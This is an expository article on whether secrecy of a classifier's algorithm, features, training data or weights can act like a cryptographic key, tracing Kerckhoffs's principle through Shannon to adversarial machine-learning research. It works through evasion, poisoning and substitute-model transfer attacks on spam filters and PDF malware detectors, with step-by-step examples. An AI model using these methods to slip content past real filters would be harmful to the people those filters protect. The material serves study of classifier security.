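# Kerckhoffs's principle in machine learning: can a classifier be secure because its algorithm or training data is secret?

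## Kerckhoffs's principle and what it asks of a secret

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system must remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short random secret that its users can replace at will. It comes from cryptography, where it is still one of the main design principles. It bears on machine learning because many programs used against adversaries, such as spam filters, malware detectors and content filters, are classifiers. A classifier sorts inputs into classes by a rule it has learned from labelled examples. Operators often keep part of a classifier secret, such as the algorithm, the training examples or the learned parameters, hoping to make it harder to fool. This secrecy can protect a classifier as a key protects a cipher only if the secret part meets the requirements for a key.

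### The article of 1883

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris and promoted Volapük, an invented language (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). His article on military ciphers appeared in two parts, in the January and February 1883 issues of the *Journal des sciences militaires*. People remember about a page of it. Much of the rest surveys the methods then known, and Guillot, in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, counts twenty-six works of cryptology among the article's references.

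Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, starts from a difference between two uses of ciphers. A few private people who want to exchange letters for a while can use almost any ingenious scheme. The commanders of an army need a method that will serve for an unlimited time, they cannot renegotiate it whenever they like, and they must never carry a paper that would help an enemy who captured them. For them he set six requirements, which in modern English come to this:

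1. The system is unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory.
2. It needs no secrecy, and the enemy can get hold of it without doing any harm.
3. Its users can pass on the key and remember it without written notes, and can change it when they want to.
4. It works over the telegraph.
5. One person can carry it and operate it alone.
6. It is easy to use, with no mental strain and no long list of rules.

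Kerckhoffs's second requirement is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. By secrecy he meant secrecy of the material part of the system (tables, code dictionaries, mechanical devices), not of the key. His argument applies even if there are no traitors. If many people hold a system that depends on secrecy, any engagement in which one of them takes part may expose it, so an army can safely issue it only to its commanders-in-chief. He condemned the code dictionary that the French army was using on this ground alone. He also rejected the Austrian colonel Fleissner's grille, a perforated plate for scrambling the letters of a message. Fleissner's improvements seemed to have made it unbreakable, but Kerckhoffs considered it unfit for war because it depended on secrecy.

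The second requirement makes little sense without the third. If the enemy may have the whole apparatus, only the key can keep him from reading the messages. But keys get lost and stolen too. Kerckhoffs mentions a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's generals, and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida. An army can recover from such a theft if it can quickly agree on a new key. Suppose instead that it declared the entire code dictionary to be "the key". This would satisfy the wording of the second requirement but improve nothing, because no officer can memorise a dictionary. He would have to carry it, and when the enemy captured it with him, the army would have to compile, print and distribute another.

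Petitcolas concludes from the two requirements that every secret is a point where a system can break, so a designer should have as few secrets as possible and make them easy to replace. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the introduction to a reprint of the article, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people often forget the requirement about replacing the key and how it interacts with the more famous requirement. The requirement about replacing the key is also the harder one for classifiers to meet.

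Kerckhoffs argued that changing keys does not make up for a weak cipher. Some authorities of his day held that a military cipher need resist for only three or four hours, because orders are soon out of date, and that a breakable cipher was tolerable if its keys could be changed. He disagreed for two reasons. A report from a besieged town to the army marching to relieve it may stay sensitive for much longer than a day. And an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message in the same key, including those that officers across the theatre of war are still sending. He called the ability to change keys essential but a "deceptive advantage", and warned against relying on it through all the accidents of a long campaign. Frequent changes limit the damage when a key is lost, but the cipher must be strong for as long as each key is in use.

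### Shannon's version

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon made the rule precise enough to use in calculations, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, T₁, T₂, … Tₘ, each of which turns messages into cryptograms, together with the probability that the users pick each one. Choosing a key means choosing one transformation from the family. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which transformation the users chose. Cryptographers call this assumption Shannon's maxim and usually shorten it to "the enemy knows the system".

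If the enemy knows the system, a single transformation provides no secrecy, however intricate it is, because the enemy has the same information as the intended receiver and can apply the inverse. Secrecy comes from the other keys that the users could have chosen. Shannon compared this to chess, where threats that nobody carries out control much of the game.

He expected the objection that a real codebreaker often does not know which system is in use, and he gave two answers. First, the definition can cover this uncertainty. If the codebreaker is unsure which of three types of cipher produced a message, the type becomes the first part of the key, and each type has a probability. Second, assuming that the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

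The first answer implies that a secret design is a kind of key. It adds only a little to the enemy's uncertainty, though, and is hard to change. An enemy who must try three types of cipher instead of one has about three times the work. In a Vigenère cipher, the key is a series of letters that the sender adds repeatedly to the message, so one more letter multiplies the number of possible keys by 26. The users can change that letter by agreement, but changing the type of cipher means retraining everyone who uses it.

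### Relying on a secret and keeping one

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule from ciphers to computer systems in 1975. Their paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* offers eight design principles, which Levchenko's (2017) course slides for *CSE 127* still present to students. One of them, "open design", holds that a protection mechanism should depend on the possession of particular keys or passwords rather than on the ignorance of attackers. Keys and passwords are easier to guard than a design. Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons for the principle. When the key is separate from the mechanism, reviewers can examine the mechanism without endangering what it protects. Sceptical users can also check that the system is good enough for their purpose, and nobody can realistically keep the design of a widely distributed system secret.

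People cite the principle in support of two different pieces of advice. The first is not to rely on the secrecy of the design, which means assuming that the enemy has the plans and building a system that is secure anyway. The second is to publish the design. The 1883 requirement contains only the first, but people confuse the two partly because Kerckhoffs also favoured the second. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, that pupils could describe to anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy. He also thought that officers who had studied codebreaking would make fewer of the mistakes that let an enemy break a good cipher. These are arguments about training and adoption, and someone could reject them all and still accept the requirement.

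Saltzer and Schroeder recorded that position in a footnote. People used to military security generally agreed that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but some would still keep the design secret, because secrecy can make an attack harder and especially can raise the attacker's risk of detection. These views are consistent, since a classified cipher satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle if it would remain secure after declassification. Publishing a weak cipher only makes its weakness easier to find. Whether a defender should publish depends on the drawbacks and benefits, which can't be weighed until it is clear what attackers can learn anyway.

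The phrase "security through obscurity" is similarly ambiguous. Here it means relying on the secrecy of a system's design as its main protection, not merely having a secret. A wall safe hidden behind a painting does not qualify, because a burglar who finds it still has to open the combination lock, whereas banknotes in a biscuit tin are protected only by their hiding place. One can tell the cases apart by asking what would still stop an attacker if the design leaked. CERIAS, a centre for information security at Purdue University, also holds that obscurity works in many cases and is not bad in itself, but that vendors and operators should not depend on it as their primary protection.

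### What makes a good key

The Caesar cipher is a simple example of a cipher with a key. It moves every letter of the message forward in the alphabet by the same number of places, so with a shift of 3, "attack" becomes "dwwdfn". The key is the shift, which can be any number from 0 to 25, though a shift of 0 leaves the message unchanged. An enemy who knows the cipher can try all 26 keys and pick the message that makes sense. The system is insecure even though its design is public and its key is secret and easy to change, because there are too few possible keys.

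The obvious fix is to substitute letters according to a scrambled alphabet that the users agree on. There are 26! = 26 × 25 × … × 1 ways to order the alphabet, which gives about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. A machine that tried a billion keys every second would need nearly 13 billion years to try them all. The cipher is still weak, because every E in the message becomes the same symbol and E is common. Kerckhoffs estimated that about one letter in five in French is an E, and he solved a short example using only that fact and some guesses at small words. A secure cipher therefore needs many keys, but they are not enough if the method leaves patterns in the message visible.

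Shannon calculated how much intercepted text is usually needed to leave only one possible solution. This length, which he called the unicity distance, is approximately H(K)/D. For equally likely keys, H(K) is the logarithm of the number of keys. D is the redundancy of the language, a measure of how predictable each letter is from the others. For the scrambled alphabet, Shannon took H(K) as about 20 and D as about 0.7, in decimal digits, which gives roughly 30 letters. (The logarithm of 26! is nearer 26.6, which would give 38.) Either way, two lines of text contain enough information to determine the key. Ordinary use can therefore reveal a key even if nobody steals it, which is another reason to want to replace it.

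A good key, then, is short, random and replaceable. It has to be short because, as Shannon observed, it must reach the other party by a channel that the enemy cannot tap, and sometimes a person has to memorise it. The scrambled alphabet is short enough, since its 26 letters fit on a slip of paper. A key is random if its users draw it from a great many possibilities, all about equally likely. A user who always picks the name of one of his children has only a handful of possible keys, however many the system allows. A key is replaceable if users can change it easily without altering the rest of the system, and if the old key gives no hint of the new one.

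A good key is also independent of everything public, so an enemy can study the system's design and the world around it for years without learning anything about which key is in use. A properly random key always has this property, but some secrets only look random. For example, a manufacturer may compute a device's password from the serial number on its case, and anyone who learns the method can then work out the password from the label. Secrets that follow from public facts matter a good deal for classifiers, whose purpose is to capture regularities in the world.

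### A spam filter and its parts

In a small example, the operator of a spam filter collects 200 e-mails and labels 100 as spam and 100 as legitimate. These labelled e-mails are the training data. The operator then chooses the features, which are the properties of a message that the filter will use. Here, they are the presence or absence of each of four words.

The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns training data into a rule. This one counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then gives the word a weight equal to the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its share in spam to its share in legitimate mail. It is a simplified version of naive Bayes, a standard method. The result below uses invented counts, chosen for convenience.

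| Word | Spam messages containing it (of 100) | Legitimate messages containing it (of 100) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 40 | 5 | +3 |
| free | 48 | 12 | +2 |
| invoice | 10 | 20 | −1 |
| meeting | 4 | 32 | −3 |

The four weights are the parameters, the numbers that training sets and that fix the filter's decisions. To judge a new message the filter adds up the weights of the words it finds. If x₁ to x₄ are 1 or 0 according to whether each word is present, the score is

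s = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 3x₄,

and the message goes to the junk folder when s is greater than zero. The equation s = 0 describes the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs at which the filter's answer changes. With four yes-or-no features there are only sixteen possible inputs, which one can picture as the corners of a four-dimensional cube, and the boundary is a flat cut through the cube with the junk on one side. Practical classifiers may have thousands or millions of parameters and boundaries that nobody can draw, but the parts have the same names.

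A spammer can attack this filter in two ways. The first is evasion, which means altering an input after training so that the unchanged classifier gives it the wrong class. A message that offers a free prize scores 3 + 2 = 5. If the spammer writes "pr1ze" instead, a human reader still understands, but the filter finds only "free" and the score drops to 2. A closing line that mentions a meeting subtracts another 3. The score is now −1, which is across the boundary, so the message reaches the inbox.

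Poisoning works earlier, on the training data, so that the classifier learns a worse rule. Suppose the operator retrains the filter from time to time and includes messages that users have marked as wanted. The spammer opens some accounts, sends them 35 harmless messages that contain "prize" and none of the other three words, and marks every one as wanted. The set of legitimate messages grows to 135, 40 of them with "prize", and the weight of that word drops from 3 to about 0.43. The other weights shift slightly because those words now appear in a smaller share of the legitimate messages. Before retraining, an advertisement that contained "prize" and "invoice" scored 2 and went to junk. After retraining, the same advertisement scores about −0.13 and reaches the inbox.

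Both attacks exploit the assumption that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Almost all learning algorithms make this assumption, as Papernot (2018) explains in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. It is reasonable for translating text, where nobody is trying to make the translator fail, but a spammer is paid to violate it. Papernot applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to machine learning systems and, under open design, judges the security gain from concealing a model to be quite limited. This judgment covers concealment as people have practised it, so some suitably chosen part of a classifier might still be able to serve as a key.

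The analogy is imperfect, though. In Shannon's scheme, the sender and receiver share a secret that the enemy lacks, and the enemy mostly listens. A spam filter has to accept messages from anyone, including the spammer, who can also open an account and see what gets through. The operator knows several things that the spammer may not: the learning algorithm, the list of four words, the 200 labelled e-mails and the four weights. The weights look most like a key because they are short and easy to store, but they are computed from the mail, not drawn at random. An operator who fears a leak and trains again on the same mail will get the same weights, 3, 2, −1 and −3. Fresh mail would give somewhat different weights, but "prize" would very probably still count against a message, because spammers do offer prizes and anyone with a mailbox can notice it. The algorithm is in textbooks, and the word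 list can be guessed. It is unclear which of these parts, if any, could serve as the key.

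## What an attacker can know about a classifier

No part of a classifier can serve as a key if outsiders can easily find it out or infer it. From 2006, researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, considered which parts a defender could reasonably expect to keep secret. They started from Kerckhoffs's principle, but a learned rule has no obvious key, so they had to judge the algorithm, the features and the training data separately.

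### The Berkeley assumptions

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) use Kerckhoffs's principle as a guideline for modelling the attacker. They say a designer should not rely on secrecy that is unlikely to last. This is milder than Kerckhoffs's 1883 requirement, which assumed that the enemy knew everything except the key. They don't mention a key, and they leave the designer to decide what will realistically stay secret.

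The group generally assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls this standard security practice, and Huang and colleagues compare it to the usual assumption about encryption algorithms. The assumption was true of the systems the group studied, including SpamBayes, a spam filter whose source code was freely available.

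The assumption matters because knowing the algorithm makes it easier to learn which inputs a classifier accepts. Barreno and colleagues consider an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic for break-ins and answers "Request denied" to anything it rejects. An attacker can map what it accepts by sending it probes. He may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space if he has no idea what kind of decision boundary the detector uses, but a few well-chosen probes may be enough if he knows the algorithm. For example, a spam filter that looks for twenty words has 2²⁰ possible inputs, slightly over a million, but if it adds up weights, as the four-word filter does, twenty weights and a threshold determine all of its answers.

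A secret algorithm would therefore be worth having if attackers could not guess it, but operators usually pick from a short list of well-known methods. An attacker who is unsure which of ten methods the operator picked can try all ten, just as Shannon's codebreaker could try three types of cipher.

Huang and colleagues see one possible secret in a public algorithm. Some algorithms start from random numbers, which the operator could keep private. These numbers seem closer to a key than anything else in an ordinary classifier, since they are random and the operator can replace them. However, keeping them secret helps only if different starting numbers lead to different decisions, and many may not. Huang and colleagues knew of no strong security guarantee from this kind of randomness.

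An attacker's knowledge of the features is harder to judge. Barreno and colleagues thought that a system with few installations might realistically keep its features secret, which fits Kerckhoffs's worry about equipment that a whole army carries. Huang and colleagues accept that an attacker may be unable to infer features designed for one particular problem, but they advise designers to check this carefully. Many features are standard for their task, as single words are for sorting documents, and an attacker may be able to approximate specialized features with simpler ones. Suppose a filter measures how much a message's vocabulary differs from the recipient's earlier correspondence. A spammer who pads his messages with everyday words will probably lower this measure even if he has never heard of it.

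The two papers differ on keeping the training data secret. Huang and colleagues find this more reasonable than keeping the other parts secret, because many organisations already protect their users' data by separate means. Barreno and colleagues had doubted that it helps much, since an attacker who knows anything about the problem already has some of the information in the training set. Both can be right, because an operator may well keep 200 e-mails private, but those e-mails are useful for training only because they resemble others that outsiders can collect. Huang and colleagues also point out that a spammer can send spam to a particular filter, that an insider may see the data directly, and that attackers may know which words are common in e-mail. In their SpamBayes experiments, an attacker who knew little more than the victim's language could make the filter unusable.

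Keeping the training data private can also make the classifier worse. Barreno and colleagues compare an intrusion detector that each site trains on its own data with one that learns from many sites. The local detector is more secret, but it has less data and cannot learn about a new attack until the attack reaches that site. The shared detector adapts faster, but anyone with access to a copy can check in advance whether an intrusion will evade it.

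Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and, in many cases, some or all of the training set. He might, for example, eavesdrop on all the network traffic while the detector gathers its data. They would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate him. Huang and colleagues warn that overestimating him can make the analysis too pessimistic. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and the data can rebuild the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack on it. If no real attacker could know that much, a designer who relied on the analysis might reject a filter that would have worked well.

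### Writing down what the attacker knows

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, turned these judgments into a checklist. Earlier work, they write, had discussed the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively and mostly for one application at a time. Their scheme has five entries:

1. The training data.
2. The feature set.
3. The learning algorithm and the kind of decision function, such as a weighted sum.
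4. The decision function itself, with its parameters.
5. The feedback available from the classifier, such as the classes it assigns to the attacker's queries.

Feedback is the odd one out, because it is a means of learning about the other four.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f). Here D is the training data, X is the feature space and f is the classification function with its trained parameters. A hat marks the attacker's own approximation, so D̂ is a set of examples that he collected himself and f̂ is a classifier that he trained on them. They describe several attackers on Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones:

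- θ =. The attacker knows nothing about the detector. He sends his malware unchanged, or scrambles its code with a general-purpose tool.
- θ = (D̂, X). He knows the features and has similar examples, so he can make his malware look more like harmless programs. This is a mimicry attack.
- θ = (D̂, X, f̂). He also knows the learning algorithm, so he can train a classifier of his own and use it to plan the attack. This is limited knowledge.
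- θ = (D, X, f). He has the real data, features and classifier. This is perfect knowledge.

More knowledge does not always change the outcome. Suppose the spammer may make two changes to the free-prize advertisement, which scored 5, either disguising a word or adding one each time. With perfect knowledge, he disguises "prize" and adds "meeting", the two words with the largest weights, and the score falls to −1 as before.

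A mimic does not know how the operator computed the weights, so Demontis and colleagues have him estimate each one as the share of malicious examples with the feature minus the share of harmless examples with it. If his own mail had the same proportions as the operator's, he would get 0.35 for "prize", 0.36 for "free", −0.10 for "invoice" and −0.28 for "meeting". He would disguise "free" and "prize", which brings the score to 0, just low enough for the inbox. Because he does not know the formula, he ends up with a second misspelt word in the advertisement. A spammer with limited knowledge would apply the operator's formula to his own mail. His weights would be slightly off, but he would choose the same two changes as the fully informed spammer as long as the weights were in the right order.

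Which entries matter depends on the attack. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker trying to evade a spam filter gains nothing from the training data or from feedback if they already know the features and weights. The training data do matter for poisoning. In the earlier example, 35 planted messages cut the weight of "prize" from 3 to about 0.43. If the operator had trained on 10,000 legitimate messages with the same proportions instead of 100, those 35 would have left the weight at about 2.9. A poisoner who doesn't know the size of the training set therefore can't tell how many messages to send.

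Current guidance uses coarser terms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that shares its title with the 2011 paper, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge. A slide presentation by Vassilev gives three levels: white-box, grey-box and black-box. A white-box attacker knows the whole classifier, which is perfect knowledge in the notation above. A black-box attacker has only the classifier's answers to his queries. A grey-box attacker is anyone in between, such as a spammer who knows the algorithm and the features but has never seen the training data, or a thief who has the training e-mails but doesn't know what the operator did with them. A claim that a filter withstands grey-box attacks therefore means little without a list of what the attacker had.

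### The spam filter, part by part

The table applies the five entries to the four-word filter, assuming that a mail provider runs it and that anyone can open an account.

| Part | Who can learn it, and how | How completely |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (200 labelled e-mails) | Spammers know which messages they sent; employees and intruders can copy the file | Outsiders know a few messages at most, but can collect similar mail; insiders can get everything |
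| Features (four words) | Any spammer can guess a word, then send two messages that differ only in that word and see where they land | In principle, every word that ever changes a verdict |
| Learning algorithm | Anyone can consult textbooks or product documentation, or ask a former employee | Completely, or down to a few candidates |
| Parameters (four weights) | Insiders can copy them; anyone with the three items above can compute them; others can estimate them from their own mail | Exactly by copying or computing, otherwise roughly |
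| Feedback | Anyone with an account can send messages to it | Verdicts on as many messages as the provider accepts, but no scores |

An attacker can compute the weights from the training data, the features and the algorithm, so an operator who keeps the weights secret but leaves the training file on a shared drive has protected neither. An attacker who only wants to evade the classifier doesn't need the training e-mails if he has the four words and their weights.

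A spammer could never discover the word "invoice" by comparing verdicts. The other three words can produce scores of −3, −1, 0, 2, 3 or 5, and subtracting 1 for "invoice" never moves any of these across the boundary. Since the word never changes a verdict, a spammer loses nothing by not knowing about it.

Feedback is the hardest kind of information for the provider to control. Barreno and colleagues mention common precautions such as suppressing bounce messages and blocking remote images, which can reveal to the sender when someone opens an e-mail. These limit what a sender can learn, but they considered it impossible to close every channel.

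### Knowing a feature and being able to change it

An attacker must also be able to change something that the classifier measures. Huang and colleagues observe that the sender of an e-mail fully controls its text but not its route or time of arrival, and cannot control the information that relays add. Defenders therefore have less reason to hide features that attackers cannot alter.

Biggio and colleagues treat this control separately and call it capability. It covers which examples and features the attacker can modify, and by how much. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu and colleagues, 2018) combines knowledge and control in one model. FAIL stands for features, algorithms, instances and leverage. The first three describe what the attacker knows about the features, the learning algorithm and the training examples, and leverage describes which features he can modify. A tester can vary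 any one of these four while holding the others fixed.

The spam filter shows why it is useful to separate what an attacker knows from what he can change. One spammer knows all four weights but can only add words to the free-prize advertisement. The best he can do is add "meeting" and "invoice", which lowers the score from 5 to 1, and the message still goes to junk. A second spammer knows only that "prize" counts against a message and "meeting" counts in its favour, but he can rewrite the text as he likes. He lowers the score to −1 and gets through, even though he knows less than the first spammer.

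Demontis and colleagues point out similar limits for Android malware, whose author can safely request extra permissions for an app but cannot remove permissions the app needs to work. Poisoning depends on how much of the training data the attacker can supply. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of the training messages.

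Suciu and colleagues used their model to study evasion and StingRay, their own targeted poisoning attack, which they found practical in four classification tasks. They varied the model's four dimensions and identified characteristics that could make a classifier more resistant to targeted poisoning. A single white-box test could not have identified these characteristics, because it gives the attacker all the information at once.

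### Perfect knowledge as the worst case

Demontis and colleagues think it unlikely that a real attacker will obtain the trained parameters, but they test against perfect knowledge anyway because it gives an upper bound on the damage. Suppose two attackers have the same goal and can make the same set of changes, but only one has perfect knowledge. That attacker can find the change that does the most damage to the real classifier. The other has to rely on an estimate and may choose a less damaging change, but he cannot do more damage because he is choosing from the same set.

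Biggio and colleagues ran such a test on a public collection of e-mail, training filters on 10,000 messages and testing them on the next 10,000. They used two kinds of linear classifier and four feature sets of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The simulated spammer knew every weight and could insert or disguise up to a set number of words in each message. The best attack on a weighted sum is easy to compute. The spammer starts with the largest weights and changes each word where doing so lowers the score, until reaching the limit. Without an attack, the two kinds of classifier performed very similarly, whatever the number of features. Under attack, all the spam got through once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the filter.

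The bound covers only attackers with the powers that the test allowed, so a test of evasion does not bound the damage a poisoner could do. The bound also holds only if the simulated attack is the best one available. This is easy to ensure for a weighted sum, but for a more complicated classifier the tester may have to search for an attack and may miss the best one. The result is then only an example of the damage an informed attacker can do, and a real attacker could do more.

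Perfect knowledge of a classifier does not guarantee a successful attack. Barreno and colleagues raised the possibility of a decision boundary that an attacker could know completely and still not be able to find a misclassified input in any reasonable amount of computing time. Such a classifier would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle without having any secret. They did not construct one.

A worst-case test is a poor guide to the damage to expect, which depends on what actual attackers know, how many of them attack, and whether a message can still sell a product after 40 of its words are altered. The likely damage may be far below the worst case, but the gap can also be narrower than it seems. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper on corrupting the training of a common type of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows the training data. It calls this assumption generally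 unrealistic, but adds that a real attacker could use a surrogate set drawn from the same distribution.

Secrecy protects a classifier to the extent that an attacker does less damage with what he can realistically learn than he would with perfect knowledge. Kerckhoffs's principle requires the damage with perfect knowledge to be tolerable, at least for a classifier with no key. If there were a key, the tester would withhold it and give the attacker everything else. To find out how much secrecy helps, a defender has to measure the damage in both cases under the same limits on what the attacker can change.

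## Evading a hidden classifier with a substitute model

The trained parameters are the part of a classifier that most resembles a key, and an operator can often keep them secret. But an attacker may not need them. He can train his own classifier for the same task, called a substitute model, look for an input that fools it, and submit that input to the hidden classifier. The attack succeeds if the input transfers, meaning that it also fools the hidden classifier. Nothing similar works on a cipher. Deciphering a message with a Caesar shift of 4 when the sender used a shift of 3 gets every letter wrong, but two spam filters with different parameters will give the same answer on most mail.

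### Why accurate classifiers agree

Let f be the hidden filter and g the spammer's substitute, and suppose that every message has one correct class. Whenever f and g give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Every disagreement is therefore a mistake by f or a mistake by g, so the probability of a disagreement is at most the sum of the two error rates:

Pr[f ≠ g] ≤ ε_f + ε_g.

If the hidden filter and the substitute are both accurate, they agree on most messages, whatever algorithms, features or training data they use. Suppose the hidden filter has an error rate of 2% and the substitute 5%. In 1,000 messages, the hidden filter makes 20 mistakes and the substitute makes 50, so they disagree on at most 70 messages and agree on at least 930. They probably agree on more, because some messages are hard for any filter, and with only two classes, two filters that misclassify the same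 message give it the same label. If the substitute repeats all 20 of the hidden filter's mistakes, they disagree on only 30 messages.

The bound also limits how much the operator's filter can differ from the spammer's without losing accuracy. A filter that disagreed with the substitute on 30% of mail would have to be wrong on at least 25%, since the substitute's mistakes can account for only 5%. Someone using a cipher can switch to an equally good key that has nothing in common with the old one. The operator can also replace his filter's parameters whenever he likes, but if the filter is to stay accurate, the new parameters must give nearly the same answers as the old ones.

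Both error rates must refer to the same mail, and an overall rate can be low even when the rate for a rare class is high. If only 100 of the 1,000 messages are spam, all 70 disagreements could be about spam. A spammer would do better to apply the bound to spam alone, using both filters' error rates on spam.

A more serious limit is that the bound covers only ordinary inputs. It guarantees that f and g rarely disagree on the mail people normally send, but a crafted message may be of a kind almost nobody sends. Suppose every fraudulent prize notice contains both "prize" and "winner", and no other message contains either word. A filter that checks only for "prize" will then agree on all ordinary mail with one that checks only for "winner". If a spammer disguises "prize", his message gets past the first filter but not the second. Agreement on ordinary inputs therefore makes transfer plausible,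 but only experiments can show whether crafted inputs transfer.

### The attack on a filter with two features

Suppose a hidden filter counts the sales words in a message, such as "prize" and "free", and the office words, such as "meeting" and "invoice". If x₁ is the number of sales words and x₂ the number of office words, the score is

s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 2,

and the message goes to junk when s is greater than zero. The spammer knows the two features but none of the numbers in the formula. He proceeds in four steps:

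1. He collects spam and legitimate mail of his own and labels it.
2. He trains a substitute on this mail. Because his mail differs from the operator's, he gets a somewhat different formula, ŝ = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3.
3. He alters his advertisement until the substitute accepts it. It has five sales words, which he wants to keep, and one office word, so he adds office words.
4. He submits the result to the hidden filter.

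| Message | Sales words | Office words | Substitute's score | Hidden filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short advertisement | 3 | 0 | 6 (junk) | 4 (junk) |
| Ordinary work e-mail | 0 | 4 | −11 (inbox) | −6 (inbox) |
| Spammer's advertisement, unaltered | 5 | 1 | 10 (junk) | 7 (junk) |
| With 5 more office words | 5 | 6 | 0 (inbox) | 2 (junk) |
| With 7 more office words | 5 | 8 | −4 (inbox) | 0 (inbox) |

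The substitute and the hidden filter agree on the two ordinary messages and the unaltered advertisement. They disagree on the advertisement with five extra office words, which gets past the substitute but not the hidden filter. Few genuine messages contain five sales words and six office words, so comparing the filters on ordinary mail would hardly reveal this kind of disagreement.

The spammer can fix this by adding two more office words. He doesn't know that he needs exactly two, so he should go as far past the substitute's boundary as he can without spoiling the advertisement. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) recommends this even when the attacker knows the classifier, because an operator can stop an input that barely crosses the boundary by slightly adjusting the threshold. Going further past the boundary requires changing more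 of the message.

The spammer can do everything except the last step on his own computer, so the operator sees only the finished message. He can also submit his training mail to the hidden filter and use its outputs as labels, which makes the attack more conspicuous and brings it closer to model extraction.

### A first test on malicious PDF files

In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues published an early test of evasion through a substitute model. They attacked malicious-PDF detectors that count how often certain keywords occur in a file. Each keyword marks a type of content, such as a comment or an action to perform when the file is opened. An attacker can't easily remove content from a PDF file without corrupting it, but the format lets him append a new version with more content, so the simulated attacker could raise the keyword counts but not lower them.

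The attacker computes the gradient of his substitute's score, which is the direction in which small changes to the input raise the score fastest. He then moves the input step by step in the opposite direction, up to a limit on the number of added keywords. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so the attack adds the most useful keyword until its count reaches the maximum, then moves on to the next.

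The researchers used 500 malicious files and 500 harmless ones. Five times, they randomly split the files into halves for training and testing, and they set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files. An attacker with perfect knowledge got almost every malicious file past a linear detector by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker with limited knowledge, who trained his own copy of the detector on only 100 files, succeeded only slightly less often.

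The limited attacker labelled his 100 files with the target's own answers, but Biggio and colleagues got similar results with the true labels because the target classified almost all of the files correctly. As the disagreement bound implies, an accurate classifier's answers are nearly the same as the true labels, which the attacker may be able to find elsewhere. His data were unusually good because the 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training files. A real attacker might have to use files from a different source.

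Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their score hardly changes far from the boundary and the gradient there gives the attack no direction to follow. The attack worked much better against them with an extra term that moves the input towards known harmless files. This term also helps an attacker who relies on a substitute model. The substitute's predictions are little more than guesses in parts of the input space where he has no examples, so he is safer staying near files he knows to be harmless.

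### What the attackers of PDFrate needed to know

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov tested the attack on PDFrate, a public online service that scored any submitted PDF file on how likely it was to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each file. The score was the percentage of its 1,000 trees that voted "malicious".

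PDFrate's designers had described 135 of its 202 features in a technical report, but the attackers did not know the other 67. Šrndić and Laskov wrote software that could change 68 features, 33 of which it could only increase. The software inserted text into a part of the file that PDFrate scanned but PDF readers skip. For example, inserting "obj obj" raised PDFrate's count of objects by two without changing what the reader displayed or which malicious code it ran.

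Many features depended on each other, so the finished files only approximated the attack's target values. For one file, the target size was about −427,000 bytes, but the actual size was 26,782 bytes.

The attacks started from 100 malicious files that were in PDFrate's own training data, which made the task harder. Before the attacks, 97 of the 100 had a score of 100%. The study compared four attackers, all of whom knew the 135 described features. One knew only these features, one also had PDFrate's training data, one also knew its algorithm and settings, and one had both. The two without the training data gathered a similar number of files from a virus-scanning service and web searches.

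Attackers could use two attacks. In the mimicry attack, the attacker made 30 versions of each malicious file, each copying the features of a different harmless file, and submitted only the version that did best against his local classifier. The gradient attack, from Biggio and colleagues, requires a smooth score, so it can't be used on a random forest, where the votes change in jumps. Attackers who used it trained a support vector machine instead, which places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The table gives the best result for each attacker.

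| Known besides the features | Attacker's local classifier | Attack | Median PDFrate score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Support vector machine, own files | Gradient | 34% |
| Algorithm | Random forest, own files | Mimicry | 37% |
| Training data | Support vector machine, PDFrate's files | Gradient | 29% |
| Algorithm and training data | Random forest, PDFrate's files | Mimicry | 28% |

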